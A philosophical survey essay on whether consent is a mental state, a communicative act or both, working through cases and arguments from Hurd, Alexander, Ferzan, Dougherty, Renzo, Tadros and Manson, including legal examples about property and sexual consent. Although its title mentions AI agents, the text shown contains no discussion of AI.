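# What Consent Is: Mental-State, Communicative and Hybrid Accounts, and What Each Requires of AI Agents

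## What consent does and what the accounts disagree about

A person who consents permits someone else to do something that would otherwise wrong her. Suppose Ben asks to borrow Ann's car and she agrees. Before she agreed, Ben owed Ann a duty to leave the car alone, because it is hers. Her agreement cancels that duty, so driving the car no longer violates her rights. Philosophers largely agree that consent works this way, including in surgery and sex. They disagree about whether Ann can consent just by making up her mind or must also say or do something that Ben could notice.

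"Ann consented" does not imply "it was all right for Ben to take the car", nor does the second claim imply the first. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, opens with a loan of this kind and notes that taking the car may still be wrong all things considered, perhaps because the trip hardly matters and Ann's family will struggle for days without a car. Ann's consent removes only her own objection. Ferzan (2016), in *Consent, Culpability, and the Law of Rape*, gives the example of a married man who has consensual sex with his mistress. He does not wrong her, but he still commits adultery. Conversely, someone who takes a neighbour's car without asking, to drive a sick child to hospital, acts permissibly, and Keiser (2022), in *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, allows that he may wrong the owner even so.

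Consent is usually written as "A consents to B's doing X", where A is the consent-giver, B the recipient, and X an action. Consent is specific to all three. In an example from *Permissive Consent* (Manson 2016), a train passenger lets a stranger take the seat beside her, but this does not let anyone else take it or let the stranger borrow her newspaper. The duty that A cancels is consent-sensitive, meaning that B owes it to A and A can release him from it by consenting. Ann cannot release Ben in this way from duties he owes to other people. If the car belongs to her sister, who has not authorised her to lend it, Ann can try to consent but will fail.

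An ability of this sort is a normative power, which is the ability to change rights and duties directly, by willing the change. The jurist Wesley Hohfeld supplied the vocabulary that Ferzan and others use for it. Ann has a claim-right that Ben not take the car, and Ben has the matching duty. Ann also has a power, because she can change that right and duty, and Ben has what Hohfeld called a liability, because she can change his position. A person who punches someone in the nose acquires a reason to make amends, but not by willing it. As Chang (2020) points out in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, reasons arise in that way from all sorts of events, including a boulder falling across a path. Chang lists promising, consenting and forgiving as the standard examples of normative powers. This definition doesn't settle whether consent needs an outward act. Promising seems to need one, but a dying man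 alone in a hospital room can forgive an old enemy without saying a word to anybody.

Hurtig is unusual in disputing the effect itself. *Consent and Normativity* describes a man who agrees to a large facial tattoo that will be expensive, painful, ugly and permanent. Hurtig argues that if the man does not realise that the reasons weigh heavily against the tattoo, he is too ill-informed for his consent to count. If he does realise it and agrees anyway, he is irrational and so not competent. Hurtig also argues that where the reasons already favour an act, consent has nothing left to change. This argument depends on a very demanding idea of competence, which would disqualify anybody who knowingly makes a poor choice. It also concerns the total balance of reasons, whereas the car case shows a change in what one person owes another. Ben does not steal Ann's car if she lends it to him, even if she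 is foolish to do so.

### When consent is valid

Hurtig's tattoo case relies on conditions that almost everyone accepts in some form. The consent-giver must be competent, which rules out young children and people who are seriously drunk or in excruciating pain. She must also know enough about what she is agreeing to, and agree freely, without coercion or manipulation. Consent is valid when it meets these conditions and so creates a permission. If Ann hands over her keys at gunpoint, Ben's duty does not change.

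The accounts disagree about what a person does when she consents, which the literature calls the ontology of consent. This is a separate question from when those conditions hold. *Consent* (Dougherty 2021), an encyclopedia entry, lists the two separately, along with a further question about which actions a given consent covers.

Authors disagree about whether invalid consent is consent at all. The philosopher John Kleinig holds that it isn't, just as an invalid vote isn't a vote. Hurtig replies that an invalid argument is still an argument. The choice of words matters little, since either way one can ask what has to be present, in a competent, informed and unforced adult, for the duty to lapse.

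The question of what consent is overlaps a little with the question of what makes it valid, though. Manson describes a woman who nods and offers her hand when a man asks to kiss it. In one variant he has threatened to kill her if she refuses, and in another he is impersonating her lover. She behaves the same way throughout, but in these two variants her behaviour creates no permission. One explanation is that she lacks freedom or information. Another, as Manson notes, is that she never performed the right mental act, because she never gave up her objection to this man's kiss. On that reading, the theory of what consent is already excludes some cases that the validity conditions would otherwise have to exclude. The cases that test the accounts are clearest when the consent-giver is sober, informed and not under threat.

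### Wronging someone and being to blame

Wronging a person means violating her right, and being culpable means being blameworthy. The two usually go together, but Ferzan gives an example of each without the other. A driver who runs someone over by pure accident wrongs that person but is not culpable. A gunman who shoots a man intending to kill him, not knowing that he is already dead, kills nobody but is culpable, and the law may punish him for attempted murder.

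Wronging someone and being to blame for it can be separated in the car case too. Suppose Ann's brother, who has always been truthful, tells Ben that Ann has agreed when she has not, and Ben takes the car. Ben violates Ann's right because she did not consent, but hardly anyone would blame him, since blame depends on what he had reason to believe.

Blame and punishment depend on whether a person is culpable, but other consequences depend on whether they did something wrong. Bolinger (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, notes that an innocent mistake does not reduce the compensation that the mistaken person owes. The wrong also affects what bystanders have reason to do. If someone took a mug without the owner's consent, other people have some reason to help the owner get it back, which they would not have if she had consented.

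The word "permissible" is used in different senses throughout this debate. Ferzan uses it for acts that wrong nobody, whatever the agent believed, and reads the philosopher Alan Wertheimer as using it for acts for which nobody is to blame. So two authors can agree on every fact about Ann and Ben and still disagree about whether Ben's act was permissible.

### Three accounts and their labels

Wertheimer set out a threefold division of accounts in his book *Consent to Sexual Relations* (2003), and Ferzan takes it over. He called the views subjective, performative and hybrid; the names attitudinalism and communicationism have the same use as his first two. Bolinger's phrase "internal assent" is a handy neutral name for whatever mental state an account requires, be it a decision to waive one's objection or something weaker. A consent signal is outward behaviour that communicates consent, such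 as words, a nod or a click. The accounts then come to this:

- Attitudinalism: A consents to B's doing X if and only if A internally assents to it.
- Communicationism, in its strict form: A consents to B's doing X if and only if A gives a consent signal for it.
- The hybrid account: A consents to B's doing X if and only if A internally assents to it and also gives a consent signal for it.

Attitudinalists accept that signals can be useful. In *The Ontology of Consent*, Alexander (2014) holds that a signal is evidence of consent and can affect how culpable the recipient is, but is not part of the consent itself. A dictionary cannot settle the disagreement because, as Keiser observes, theorists on all sides accept that people use "consent" for several different things.

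Authors apply these labels differently. Renzo defines the "behavioural view" as one on which A must both form the mental state and communicate it, which is the hybrid account. He lists Dougherty's 2015 article on consent as communication among the behavioural views, while Bolinger lists it among the hybrid ones. Hubert Schnüriger, whose handbook chapter is summarised in the blog post *Overview on the metaphysics of consent*, would classify most hybrid views as performative, because he thinks performing an act of consent already involves something in the mind. On his view, a person who happens to make the conventional movements has not necessarily consented.

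Almost everyone in the literature thinks that consent must be intentional, and Keiser remarks that few people hold a purely behavioural view. The confusion arises because "intentional" can mean either that Ann intends to communicate permission to Ben or that she has really given up her objection to his taking the car. She could do the first without the second if she says yes only to please him. So an author can require a communicative intention without requiring internal assent.

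It is safer to classify an account by which conditions it makes necessary and sufficient for consent than by its label. Attitudinalists hold that internal assent is both necessary and sufficient, and that a signal is neither. Strict communicationists hold the reverse. Hybrid theorists hold that both are necessary and that neither is sufficient alone. Some theorists answer only part of the question, which the labels obscure. Bolinger argues that communicative behaviour is ordinarily sufficient and that an intention to consent is not strictly necessary, which leaves open whether a signal is always required. Those who do require a signal also disagree about whether it needs uptake, meaning that the recipient understands it, or whether a sincere attempt to communicate is enough.

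### Where the accounts give different answers

Internal assent can be present or absent, and so can the signal. That makes four combinations.

| Ann's state and behaviour | Attitudinalism | Strict communicationism | Hybrid account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assent and signal | Consent | Consent | Consent |
| Assent, no signal | Consent | No consent | No consent |
| Signal, no assent | No consent | Consent | No consent |
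| Neither | No consent | No consent | No consent |

The accounts agree on the top and bottom rows, which cover most ordinary cases. An argument for one account over the others therefore has to be about the middle rows.

The accounts disagree about cases where someone assents without signalling it. For example, Ann decides over breakfast that Ben may have her car, but he takes it before she can tell him, with no idea what she decided. Communicationists and hybrid theorists hold that he violates her right. Attitudinalists hold that he does not, but they can still blame him because he had no good reason to think she agreed, just as they can blame a gunman whose target, unknown to him, was already dead.

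Manson gives a sharper case of this type. A woman has decided to let a suitor kiss her hand, but when he asks, she says no because a richer suitor is watching and she does not want to lose him. The first man kisses her hand anyway. Manson thinks he plainly wrongs her and is not merely blameworthy. Many readers will agree, but this woman explicitly refuses, while Ann is only silent. One might hold that going against an explicit "no" is itself a wrong and still think that Ann's silent decision released Ben.

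Manson gives another case, in which someone signals consent without assenting. A woman has bought a vintage motorcycle that she believes does not run. Her boss asks to ride it. She would refuse if she thought it worked, and she has not given up her objection, but she wants to please him. She tells him to come round and ride it, planning to act surprised when the engine fails. The engine starts, and he rides it. On an attitudinal or a hybrid account, the boss has wronged her, even if he is blameless. On a communicative account he has done nothing wrong, and Manson finds it hard to see how a man who acts on her freely spoken permission could wrong her.

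Intuitions about such cases give limited help in choosing between the accounts. Bolinger suspects that they often follow the theory a person already holds. Each side can also adjust its judgement of blame, so the accounts can largely agree about how badly the recipient behaved. They still disagree about whether he violated a right, and therefore about whether he owes compensation. The hybrid account is the most restrictive of the three, because it agrees with communicationism that Ann's silent decision gave Ben no permission and with attitudinalism that the boss had none either.

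## Consent as a mental state

Attitudinalists hold that Ann releases Ben from his duty at the moment she makes up her mind, whether or not he ever finds out. They disagree about which mental state does this. Keiser writes their shared claim as a schema: A consents to B's doing X just in case A has mental state ψ. In fairly ordinary cases, the answer to whether A has consented can depend on which state ψ is.

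### Four candidates for the attitude

Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, identifies consent with an intention that the other person do the act. Her model is criminal law, where courts consider what a defendant had in mind as well as what he did. If a crime requires the defendant to know that he is doing a certain thing, a person consents only if she intends him to do that same thing. So a woman who sleeps with a man because she mistakes him for Robert Redford has not consented to sex with him, however willing she seems, because he is not the man she intended to sleep with. Hurd allows that he may still be blameless if he reasonably believed that she was consenting.

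Alexander (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent (II)*, from the same symposium, objects that nobody can intend another person's act. He adds that people who consent are often "relieved, not frustrated" when the other person never uses the permission. On his account, the person consenting intends only to give up her own moral objection, which he later described as waiving one's moral or legal objection to the act. This requires some idea of what a moral objection is, whereas a person can intend that a friend come to dinner without thinking about rights.

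In *Some Common Confusions About Consent in Rape Cases*, Westen describes three forms of acquiescence. A person may choose an act because she desires it unconditionally or because she prefers it under the circumstances, even terrible ones, or she may be indifferent enough to let others decide whether it happens. Hurd's *The Logic of Consent*, a review of Westen's book of that title, discusses the book's opening case, in which an intruder with a knife threatened a Texas woman and she agreed to submit to sex if he wore a condom. Westen holds that she consented in fact, because she chose this over what she believed to be the alternatives, but that her choice gave the man no defence, because she was not free enough. Hurd replies that coerced consent is not consent. Their dispute is partly about the word "consent", but it shows how little acquiescence requires.

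Acquiescence may be too little for consent. Alexander objects that a person can acquiesce in something she opposes simply because she knows she cannot stop it. Ferzan agrees, and so speaks of *willed* acquiescence, an internal choice to allow the act, which she describes as the thought "this is okay with me". She hesitates to adopt Alexander's own formula because people rarely think about their rights as such. When Ann thinks that Ben may as well take the car, she isn't thinking about her claim-right against him. Ferzan is content to leave the exact wording for later, as long as some choice of this kind is enough to drop the right.

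### Hoping, wanting and never having thought about it

Only the first of these three people seems to have permitted anything. Dan's brother-in-law asks to stay for the weekend, and Dan decides to let him, while hoping he will find a hotel. Ella would love a colleague to kiss her but has not decided whether to let him. Farid has never thought about whether his neighbours may cut across his lawn.

| Proposed attitude | Dan's guest | Ella's kiss | Farid's lawn |
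|---|---|---|---|
| Intending that the other person act | No consent | No consent | No consent |
| Waiving one's objection | Consent | No consent | No consent |
| Desiring, preferring or being indifferent | Unclear | Consent, if desire is enough | No consent |
| Choosing to allow the act | Consent | No consent | No consent |

Dan's case is a problem for Hurd's account. Dan does not intend that his brother-in-law come, so the account implies that he has not consented and that his brother-in-law wrongs him by turning up on Friday, which is hard to believe. Hurd could answer that Dan has a conditional intention that his brother-in-law come if he wants to. But an intention to leave the matter up to the guest is very close to an intention to permit the visit, which is Alexander's proposal. Cases like Dan's are not rare. Renzo gives the example of someone who offers a friend the use of a car as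 a sign of affection and does not care whether the friend ever drives it.

Westen's three forms do not fit Dan well either. He neither desires the visit nor is indifferent to it. He may prefer having said yes to having said no, but that preference concerns what he permits, not what his brother-in-law does.

Ella's case depends on the difference between desiring something and permitting it. Renzo illustrates this with two imaginary devices. The first reliably lights up when a person wants something, such as a nap, a pizza or a kiss. It would help the colleague decide whether to move closer to Ella or leave the room, but he would still have to wait, because people can decide against what they want. The second lights up only when a person waives her claim. Renzo thinks that once it does, the colleague no longer has to wait.

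Bolinger remarks that no attitudinalist identifies consent with simply desiring the act. Westen comes closest. In his book, as Hurd quotes it, an unconditional desire is enough for consent, so Ella would already have consented. In his article, the person must *choose* the act as something she desires, which Ella has not done. Attitudinalists would do better to defend the article's wording.

A New York prosecution that Ferzan takes from Westen's book shows that the choice between these attitudes can matter in practice. A prisoner complained that a fellow inmate was forcing him into sexual acts, but he refused protection and asked the police to watch the next incident instead. The court found that he had subjectively assented, which ruled out a conviction for rape. Ferzan agrees and adds that the prisoner did not feel wronged. On Hurd's account he arguably consented, because he presumably wanted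 the act to take place so that he could prove his complaint. It is difficult to see how he could have consented on Alexander's account, since someone collecting evidence for a complaint has not given it up.

Farid's case is easier. He has no attitude to people crossing his lawn, so he has not intended, waived or chosen anything. Simons (2026), in *A New Framework for Understanding Consent in Tort Law*, similarly holds that people who are asleep, unconscious or merely surprised do not actually consent. Others are sometimes justified in going ahead if they have no reason to think the person would have refused, but Simons treats this as a separate justification, which he calls presumed consent. A theory that defined consent as not being opposed to the act would wrongly count Farid as consenting, since nobody is opposed to what he has never considered. Keiser uses such a definition, but only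 as a simplified model for her own argument.

A person can consent to acts without picturing each one separately. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, describes a man who tells one neighbour that all the neighbours are welcome to use his pool. Another neighbour, who has not heard about this, goes for a swim. She does not trespass, because the owner's decision covers her even if he never thought about her in particular.

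The attitude also has to be present when the act happens. Ferzan imagines that she sees a neighbour walking across her lawn and thinks this is fine. She argues that he does not wrong her from then on, but this does not apply to the steps he took before she noticed him. Renzo holds that a person cannot consent to what has already happened, because others could then never be sure they had respected that person's wishes.

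### The argument from autonomy

All four attitudes are private, so why think that any of them could change what Ben owes Ann? The usual answer appeals to autonomy, meaning a person's control over her own life. Hurd, in her review of Westen, takes a short route: if consent has its power because it is an autonomous choice, and a choice is a mental state, then consent is a mental state. Ferzan argues from what the power protects. With a step that Renzo makes explicit, the argument runs:

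1. People have the power to consent because it is valuable for them to control the duties that others owe them.
2. A power that exists because it serves a purpose works in whatever way serves that purpose best.
3. A person has the most control over those duties if choosing is enough to cancel them.
4. So choosing is enough.

Few people dispute that such control is valuable. Renzo's examples are surgery, a neighbour who comes in to water the plants, and paying for a pizza. Without the power to consent, a person could get these things only if somebody wronged her by touching her, entering her home or taking her money.

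The inference from the power's purpose to how it works is less secure. Renzo grants that readers may doubt that the power's value explains why we have it. Even if it does, a useful power can be subject to formalities. The power to make a will exists partly for the benefit of the person making it, yet the law commonly requires that person to sign a document before witnesses. This slightly reduces people's control on a given day but leads to fewer mistakes and disputes. A defender of the argument would have to explain why morality has no such requirements for consent.

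Another claim is that choosing gives the most control. Renzo compares this with the view that consent needs uptake, so that Ben has to understand what Ann is telling him. On that view, her power to consent depends on luck, because Ben may be distracted when she speaks or his spam filter may catch her email. If her choice is enough, such accidents can't prevent her from consenting.

The comparison is closer if consent requires only an attempt to communicate, as the philosopher Victor Tadros argues, since Ann can usually make an attempt whenever she likes. To separate the two views, Renzo needs a case in which someone cannot make an attempt. He describes a father watching on a security camera as his estranged son is about to take money from the father's car. The father has no way of reaching him, but he wants neither his son to become a thief nor to be the victim of a theft himself, so he waives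 his claim to the money. Renzo holds that the son then does not steal it, though he still treats his father disrespectfully.

One might say instead that the father forgives a theft. Renzo replies by contrasting him with the bishop in *Les Misérables*, who can forgive Jean Valjean for taking his silver only because Valjean has already wronged him. The father would rather prevent the wrong, and a power to do that is worth having. Renzo accepts that intuitions about the case will differ and rests his conclusion on the value of the power, so the example carries little weight with anyone who doubts that people have the most valuable form of it.

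Hurtig's *Consent and Normativity* describes three cases. In the first, people can communicate only by letter. A host writes on Monday that a friend is welcome to stay, and the friend reads the letter on Wednesday. Hurtig thinks it obvious that the host consented on Monday. In the second, a volunteer for a medical study fills in a consent form, which then gets lost. In the third, a paralysed patient whose mind is clear agrees to an operation but can neither speak nor signal. The letter and the form count against requiring uptake, but in both cases the person has written something down and tried to pass it on. The paralysed patient is the only one whose consent, if she gives it, is purely in thought.

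Hurtig also argues that moral relations can change without anyone noticing. If a man secretly betrays his best friend, the friend no longer owes him a friend's special concern, even if the friend doesn't know it. A legislature can also give citizens rights that they have not heard of. These examples show that duties can change before the other party learns of it, but not that a private decision can change them, since a betrayal is usually something a person does, and a legislature has to pass a law.

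Renzo raises a difficulty for Ferzan's version in particular. Ferzan holds that the power to promise, like the power to consent, rests on autonomy, but she accepts that an uncommunicated promise is only a silent vow and gives nobody a right. So an appeal to autonomy cannot by itself establish that choosing is enough for consent. The two powers may differ in some further way, and Renzo mentions the common view that a promise binds only if the other party accepts it, whereas consent needs no acceptance.

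The argument also considers only the consent-giver. Bolinger grants that attitudinalism looks very attractive if all that matters is a person's interest in deciding for herself whether an act wrongs her. But Ben also has an interest in knowing what he owes Ann, so that he can avoid wronging her. Renzo agrees, and thinks that limits on the power can protect Ben. On this view, Ann cannot revoke her consent to a drive that Ben has already taken, or change her mind in secret while deliberately leading him to believe that he still has her permission.

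### The analogy with abandoning property

Dougherty's argument that consent requires communication began from the similarity between consent and promising, which seems to require communication. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) agree with him about promises but disagree about consent. They also object that his view misjudges how culpable people are. Alexander and Ferzan compare consent with a different normative power, the power to abandon property.

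Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, quotes Alexander's example before replying to it. Jane is tired of her unreliable lawn mower and leaves it in the driveway, intending never to claim it again. Jim takes it. According to Alexander, Jim has not stolen it, because nobody owned it any longer. Even if Jim believed it was still Jane's, he would be guilty only of attempted theft. Ferzan says the same of a bicycle whose owner simply decides to leave it unclaimed. If a person can give up all her rights over a thing just by deciding to, it seems she could also let somebody borrow it that way.

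The law of abandonment does not clearly support the mental-state view because, as Ferzan acknowledges, it requires an act of relinquishment as well as an intention to abandon. She thinks courts require the act as a precaution, because they need visible proof, but that the decision itself ends ownership. Dougherty finds this tendentious. Without an independent argument that abandonment is mental, he sees no reason to reject the simpler reading that the act is part of abandonment.

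In Dougherty's main counterexample, Harriet leaves her scarf at Ian's party, and Ian messages to tell her. She decides to abandon it because it is not worth the journey, and she does not reply. Later she thinks she was being lazy and writes to arrange a time to collect it. Dougherty holds that she is still entitled to the scarf and is not asking Ian for a present. But abandonment is final, so if her decision had been enough to abandon the scarf, it would no longer have been hers to claim.

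Alexander could reply that an ownerless scarf belongs to whoever next takes it intending to keep it, as the mower did. Harriet might then regain ownership by collecting it before Ian decides to keep it. This would explain how she could get the scarf back, but not why Ian should hand it over while it is no more hers than his.

Dougherty also argues that the appeal to autonomy supports requiring behaviour instead. If Harriet's decision is enough to abandon the scarf, she loses the freedom to change her mind before she has told anyone. If abandonment requires behaviour, she keeps that freedom with almost no added burden. She does not have to announce anything, because failing to claim the scarf for long enough will count as giving it up.

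This is a good reply to the claim that abandonment is mental, but it has less bearing on consent. A person who abandons something cannot take it back at will, whereas people can usually withdraw consent before the other person acts. If Ann decides at breakfast that Ben may take the car, she can decide by lunch that he may not, and an attitudinalist can say that both decisions took effect. So Harriet's case removes one reason for thinking that consent requires no behaviour, but it does not show that consent requires it.

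Dougherty's other reply would apply even if he were wrong about the scarf. Some property rules depend on social or legal convention, such as who inherits when a person dies without a will. The rules of abandonment look conventional too, since they are complicated and differ between land and movable goods. But many people find it implausible that a person's sexual rights depend much on convention, and Dougherty thinks these rights are much the same in every society. If so, a society's rules for abandoning property are a poor guide to consent over one's body.

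Ferzan had anticipated part of this. She accepts that unwanted sex is incomparably worse than trampled grass, but maintains that consent makes both permissible in the same way, and that anyone who disagrees should say what the difference is. Dougherty tries to do so with the point about convention. That point raises a problem for everyone in the debate, because all sides use lawns, pools and cars as their standard examples, and these may be reliable only for property.

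Renzo doubts that analogies can settle whether consent requires communication. He argues that anyone who compares consent with promising has already assumed that it does, and anyone who compares it with abandonment has assumed that it does not. That seems right unless someone gives an independent reason to prefer one comparison.

### What communication is for

If consent is a mental state, Ann's "yes" is roughly like a receipt for a payment. Ben learns from it that his duty has already lapsed and can act accordingly, but the "yes" does not make the duty lapse. Renzo supports this with the example of a device that detects waivers. If Ben could see on its screen that Ann had waived her claim to the car, it is unclear what he would gain by waiting for her to tell him, apart from a check that he had read the screen correctly.

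American tort law has gone some way towards this view, at least on paper. Ferzan cites a 2015 draft of the third *Restatement*, under which a person consents if she is "subjectively willing" for the conduct to occur, and need not communicate this. In an older illustration, a patient agrees to an operation on his nose. He also wants his tonsils out but forgets to mention it. The surgeon removes them anyway and is not liable, because the patient was willing. It is unclear from the illustration whether the patient had permitted the removal or only wanted it. Ferzan also reports that the *Restatement*'s notes cite no real case of this kind and that Simons found none in an earlier survey, so nobody knows how a court would treat the surgeon.

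Communication does affect culpability. Ben is to blame if he takes the car with no reason to think Ann has agreed, even if she privately has. Hurd notes that the law can typically convict someone who is culpable but has done no wrong only of an attempt. Ferzan thinks "attempt" accurately describes what such a person did, and that attitudinalism therefore does not let reckless people off.

An obvious worry is that Ben cannot see Ann's attitude, so he may act without permission however careful he is. Bolinger argues that other people can rely on consent only if it is observable. Attitudinalists answer that Ben is excused if he had good reason to think Ann agreed.

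A legal system can adopt attitudinalism, defining consent as a mental state, and still punish people for unreasonable mistakes about it. The law applied in the English case of *Morgan*, which Hurd discusses, was more lenient. A husband encouraged military subordinates to have sex with his wife and assured them that she would be willing even if she resisted, but she was not willing. The court held that men who genuinely believed the woman was consenting could not be guilty of rape, because the offence required them to know that she was not. Hurd thinks the court read the law correctly, though the men perhaps should have known better.

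A conscientious person like Ben, however, would rather avoid wronging Ann than be excused for it. Renzo replies that requiring an attempt to communicate would not fully protect Ben either, since attempts can go wrong. Renzo adds that if Ann intentionally leads Ben to believe he has her permission, she forfeits her claim against him. This rule would cover Manson's motorcycle owner, who told her boss he could ride her motorcycle when she thought it would not start. It would not help Ben if Ann had misled him by accident.

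## Why consent may need outward behaviour

Critics of attitudinalism hold that Ben's duty remains until Ann does something outward, whatever she has decided. Dougherty observed in 2015 that philosophers had reported opposite intuitions about uncommunicated decisions to consent, sometimes about the same case. Dougherty, Tadros and Manson each argue from a more general claim about duties or reasons instead of from intuitions about such cases.

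### The comparison with promising

Dougherty's 2015 article *Yes Means Yes*, as he later quotes it, claims that valid consent "always requires public behavior", and that this behaviour must "take the form of communication in the case of high-stakes consent". Renzo explains that communication is not required for interactions where going ahead without consent would not be a significant wrong. Borrowing a pen might be one of these, but surgery and sex clearly are not.

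Promising creates a duty, while consenting cancels one. If Ann promises Ben a lift, she takes on a duty to him, and if she lends him her car, she cancels one of his duties to her. Smith (2024) explains in *Does morally valid consent require communication?* that the duties are otherwise alike. The person owed the duty controls it and can release the other person from it. A breach wrongs the person owed the duty in particular, and whoever commits it ought to make amends, for instance by apologising. Shiffrin also groups consent with promising as a communicative activity.

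Dougherty illustrates the likeness between consent and promising with an exchange of favours, described in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Why Communication is Needed for Consent* (2016). Paula lets Tim use her car while she is away, and in return he promises to water her plants. Tim has to communicate to make his promise, and Dougherty thinks it would be odd if Paula could give her consent entirely in her head.

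Consent is most like releasing someone from a promise, because both cancel a duty. Suppose Ben has promised to drive Ann to the airport. The argument then runs:

1. Ann can release Ben from his promise only by communicating with him.
2. When she consents to his taking her car, she also releases him from a duty that he owes her.
3. Nothing about the duty to leave her car alone makes it easier to cancel than the promise.
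4. So she can consent to his taking the car only by communicating with him.

Dougherty argues that promises need communication because of what they are for. They let people rely on each other, give the recipient some authority over what the promiser does, and build trust. If Ben forgets about the airport, Ann can hold him to account only if both of them believe that he promised and each knows that the other believes it. Communication is the most reliable way to create this common belief. Consent allows intimacy, lets a surgeon alter a patient's body, and lets people share what they own. Dougherty argues that these uses also depend on both parties knowing whether consent has been given.

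But people can sometimes know this without communicating. Philosophical Disquisitions describes someone who always looks after a friend's cat during the holidays. Both may come to believe that he has a duty to do it, although neither has ever said so. Renzo thinks that partners, siblings and close friends can sometimes tell that the other has decided to permit something before either tries to say so. Dougherty writes only that the behaviour must "typically" be communication. So the need for common belief supports only a strong presumption that people should communicate. To justify the strict requirement for high-stakes consent, Dougherty would have to add that people should not depend on reading each other correctly when a mistake would be grave.

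According to Smith, Alexander and colleagues reject the comparison with promising because a promise creates an obligation, whereas consent only removes one. Smith replies that this doesn't fit their view of releasing people from promises. When Ann releases Ben from his promise to do the airport run, she creates no obligation, yet they accept that she has to tell him. When she withdraws her consent to his using the car, she does create one, since he must once again leave it alone, yet they hold that she can do this silently. If creating an obligation were what made communication necessary, they would have to say the opposite in both cases.

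Smith also follows Shiffrin in claiming that consent creates an obligation, because a person who consents may not complain afterwards. This is less persuasive. Ann may have no grounds for complaint simply because Ben no longer wrongs her, in which case her supposed obligation is just the loss of her right.

Renzo's suggestion that promises differ because they need acceptance has a weakness similar to that of the reply about obligations. Ben can turn down a promise made to him, but it is doubtful that he has to accept being released from a promise he has made.

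An attitudinalist might do better to deny that releasing someone from a promise requires communication. Suppose Ann privately decides to take the train, and Ben, who has forgotten his promise to her, never turns up. Perhaps he breaks no promise and deserves blame only for forgetting. This would make attitudinalism consistent, but it gives up the common belief that release requires communication, which Alexander and colleagues wanted to keep. The comparison with promises will not persuade anyone willing to give up that belief.

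### Tadros on what duties are for

Victor Tadros's argument, in his book *Wrongs and Crimes* (2016), does not depend on promising. He holds that the primary function of a duty is to constrain how a person reasons about what to do. Renzo illustrates this with a doctor who could save five patients by letting another die and transplanting his organs. Saving the five would be valuable, but her duty to him means that she may not treat it as an option. In the same way, Ben may not treat Ann's car as available to him, however useful it would be. The argument continues:

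1. To consent is to carry out an intention to free the recipient's reasoning from such a constraint.
2. Nobody can intend to do what she believes is impossible.
3. Ann believes that she cannot affect Ben's reasoning without communicating with him.
4. So she cannot consent without trying to communicate with him.

Tadros requires only an attempt to communicate consent. If Ann tries to tell Ben that she consents and he misses it, his duty has still lapsed, and he is failing to notice a reason that he has. Tadros adds that it seems incoherent to claim to consent while intending to keep the consent secret from its recipient.

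Because the argument depends on what Ann believes, Tadros accepts a curious result: a person who thinks she is telepathic can consent by trying to transmit the thought, even though she does nothing that anyone could see. In *On Wrongs and Crimes*, a response to the book, Dougherty (2018) therefore counts Tadros's account as a sophisticated mental view. In practice, a rational person who tries to communicate will nearly always do something visible.

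Renzo accepts that wanting to consent in secret may be incoherent but thinks this proves little, because Ann may not want to keep her decision secret. If she decides at breakfast and plans to tell Ben at lunch, his duty could still have lapsed at breakfast.

Renzo replies mainly with the case of the father at the security camera. The father knows he cannot reach his son, so he isn't trying to affect his son's reasoning when he waives his claim to the money. If this waiver counts as consent, a person can consent without carrying out the intention that Tadros describes.

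Renzo argues that the theft leaves the father with a hard choice but does not coerce him, and so does not invalidate his consent. Suppose the attempted theft had caused an accident that injured the father, who could now save his hand only by letting his son amputate a finger. His consent to the amputation would be valid. The son does not make a threat or try to control his father's decision in either case.

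A defender of Tadros can still say that the father only wishes he could make the money a gift. To answer this, Renzo has to rely on his argument from the value of the power.

Dougherty uses an example from Ferzan to make a simpler objection to Tadros's argument. Ferzan sees someone about to walk across her lawn and is too far away to say anything. She believes that deciding "this is okay with me" is enough for consent, so she decides it. She has sincerely tried to consent without trying to communicate. She may not have succeeded, but if Tadros is right about what must go on in the mind of anyone who tries to consent, her attempt should have been impossible.

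Dougherty also considers a reading of the argument that doesn't depend on psychology. If duties exist to guide people's reasoning, people ought to be able to find out what their duties are. Ben cannot discover a decision that Ann keeps to herself, which counts against attitudinalism. But he also cannot discover a failed attempt to tell him, so on this reading the argument best supports requiring uptake, a requirement Tadros rejects. Tadros says that after a failed attempt Ben has a reason that he fails to notice, but an attitudinalist can say the same about Ann's silent decision.

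### Manson on intending to be recognised

Manson, in *Permissive consent*, draws on a distinction that the philosopher David Enoch makes between two ways of giving someone a reason. If Ann tells Ben that the rain has stopped, he acquires a reason to take down his umbrella. She only triggers this reason, because he already had reason to take it down once the rain stopped. When a colonel orders a soldier to attack, the soldier's new reason comes from the order itself. Enoch calls this robust reason-giving. Manson extends the idea to cover any change in another person's reasons. To change Ben's reasons robustly, Ann must act with these intentions:

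- She intends to change Ben's reasons.
- She intends him to recognise that she intends this.
- She intends the change to depend, in an appropriate way, on his recognising it.

Almost any words or gesture can convey consent or an order, provided that the other person can recognise their purpose. A colonel can order an attack with an agreed code phrase about the weather in Florida. If he sends a prepared order by accident, he has not given an order, because he did not intend to. A dictator's son with no military rank cannot give orders either. Soldiers may attack when he tells them to because they fear his father, but then his "order" is a kind of threat.

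Manson argues that consent has the same structure as an order, although it removes a duty rather than imposing one. He points out that officers also remove duties when they revoke orders. When the colonel calls off the attack, he releases the soldier with the same kind of intention he had when he gave the order. On this account, Ann cannot consent merely by deciding to let Ben take the car, just as the colonel cannot give an order merely by deciding to, because a private decision gives the other person nothing to recognise.

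Manson applies the same argument to hybrid accounts on which a "yes" expresses an act of consent that has already happened in the mind. On his view, saying "yes" is the act of consent, just as shouting "attack" is giving the order.

He supports the comparison with an imaginary surgeon. A patient signs a consent form, and the surgeon thanks her for the information and promises to take it into account when deciding whether he may operate. The reply is absurd because the decision was hers and she has made it. The example is good evidence that consent has a kind of authority, but weaker evidence that the authority comes from her signature, since an attitudinalist can say that she settled the question when she made up her mind and that the surgeon learned this from the form.

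Attitudinalists can also object that a silent decision changes what Ben really has reason to do, even if things look the same to him. Manson agrees that private changes of mind sometimes have this effect. If a religious woman loses her faith, remarks that would once have wronged her may no longer do so. But she does not exercise a power over other people by losing her faith, whereas to consent is to deliberately change another person's reasons.

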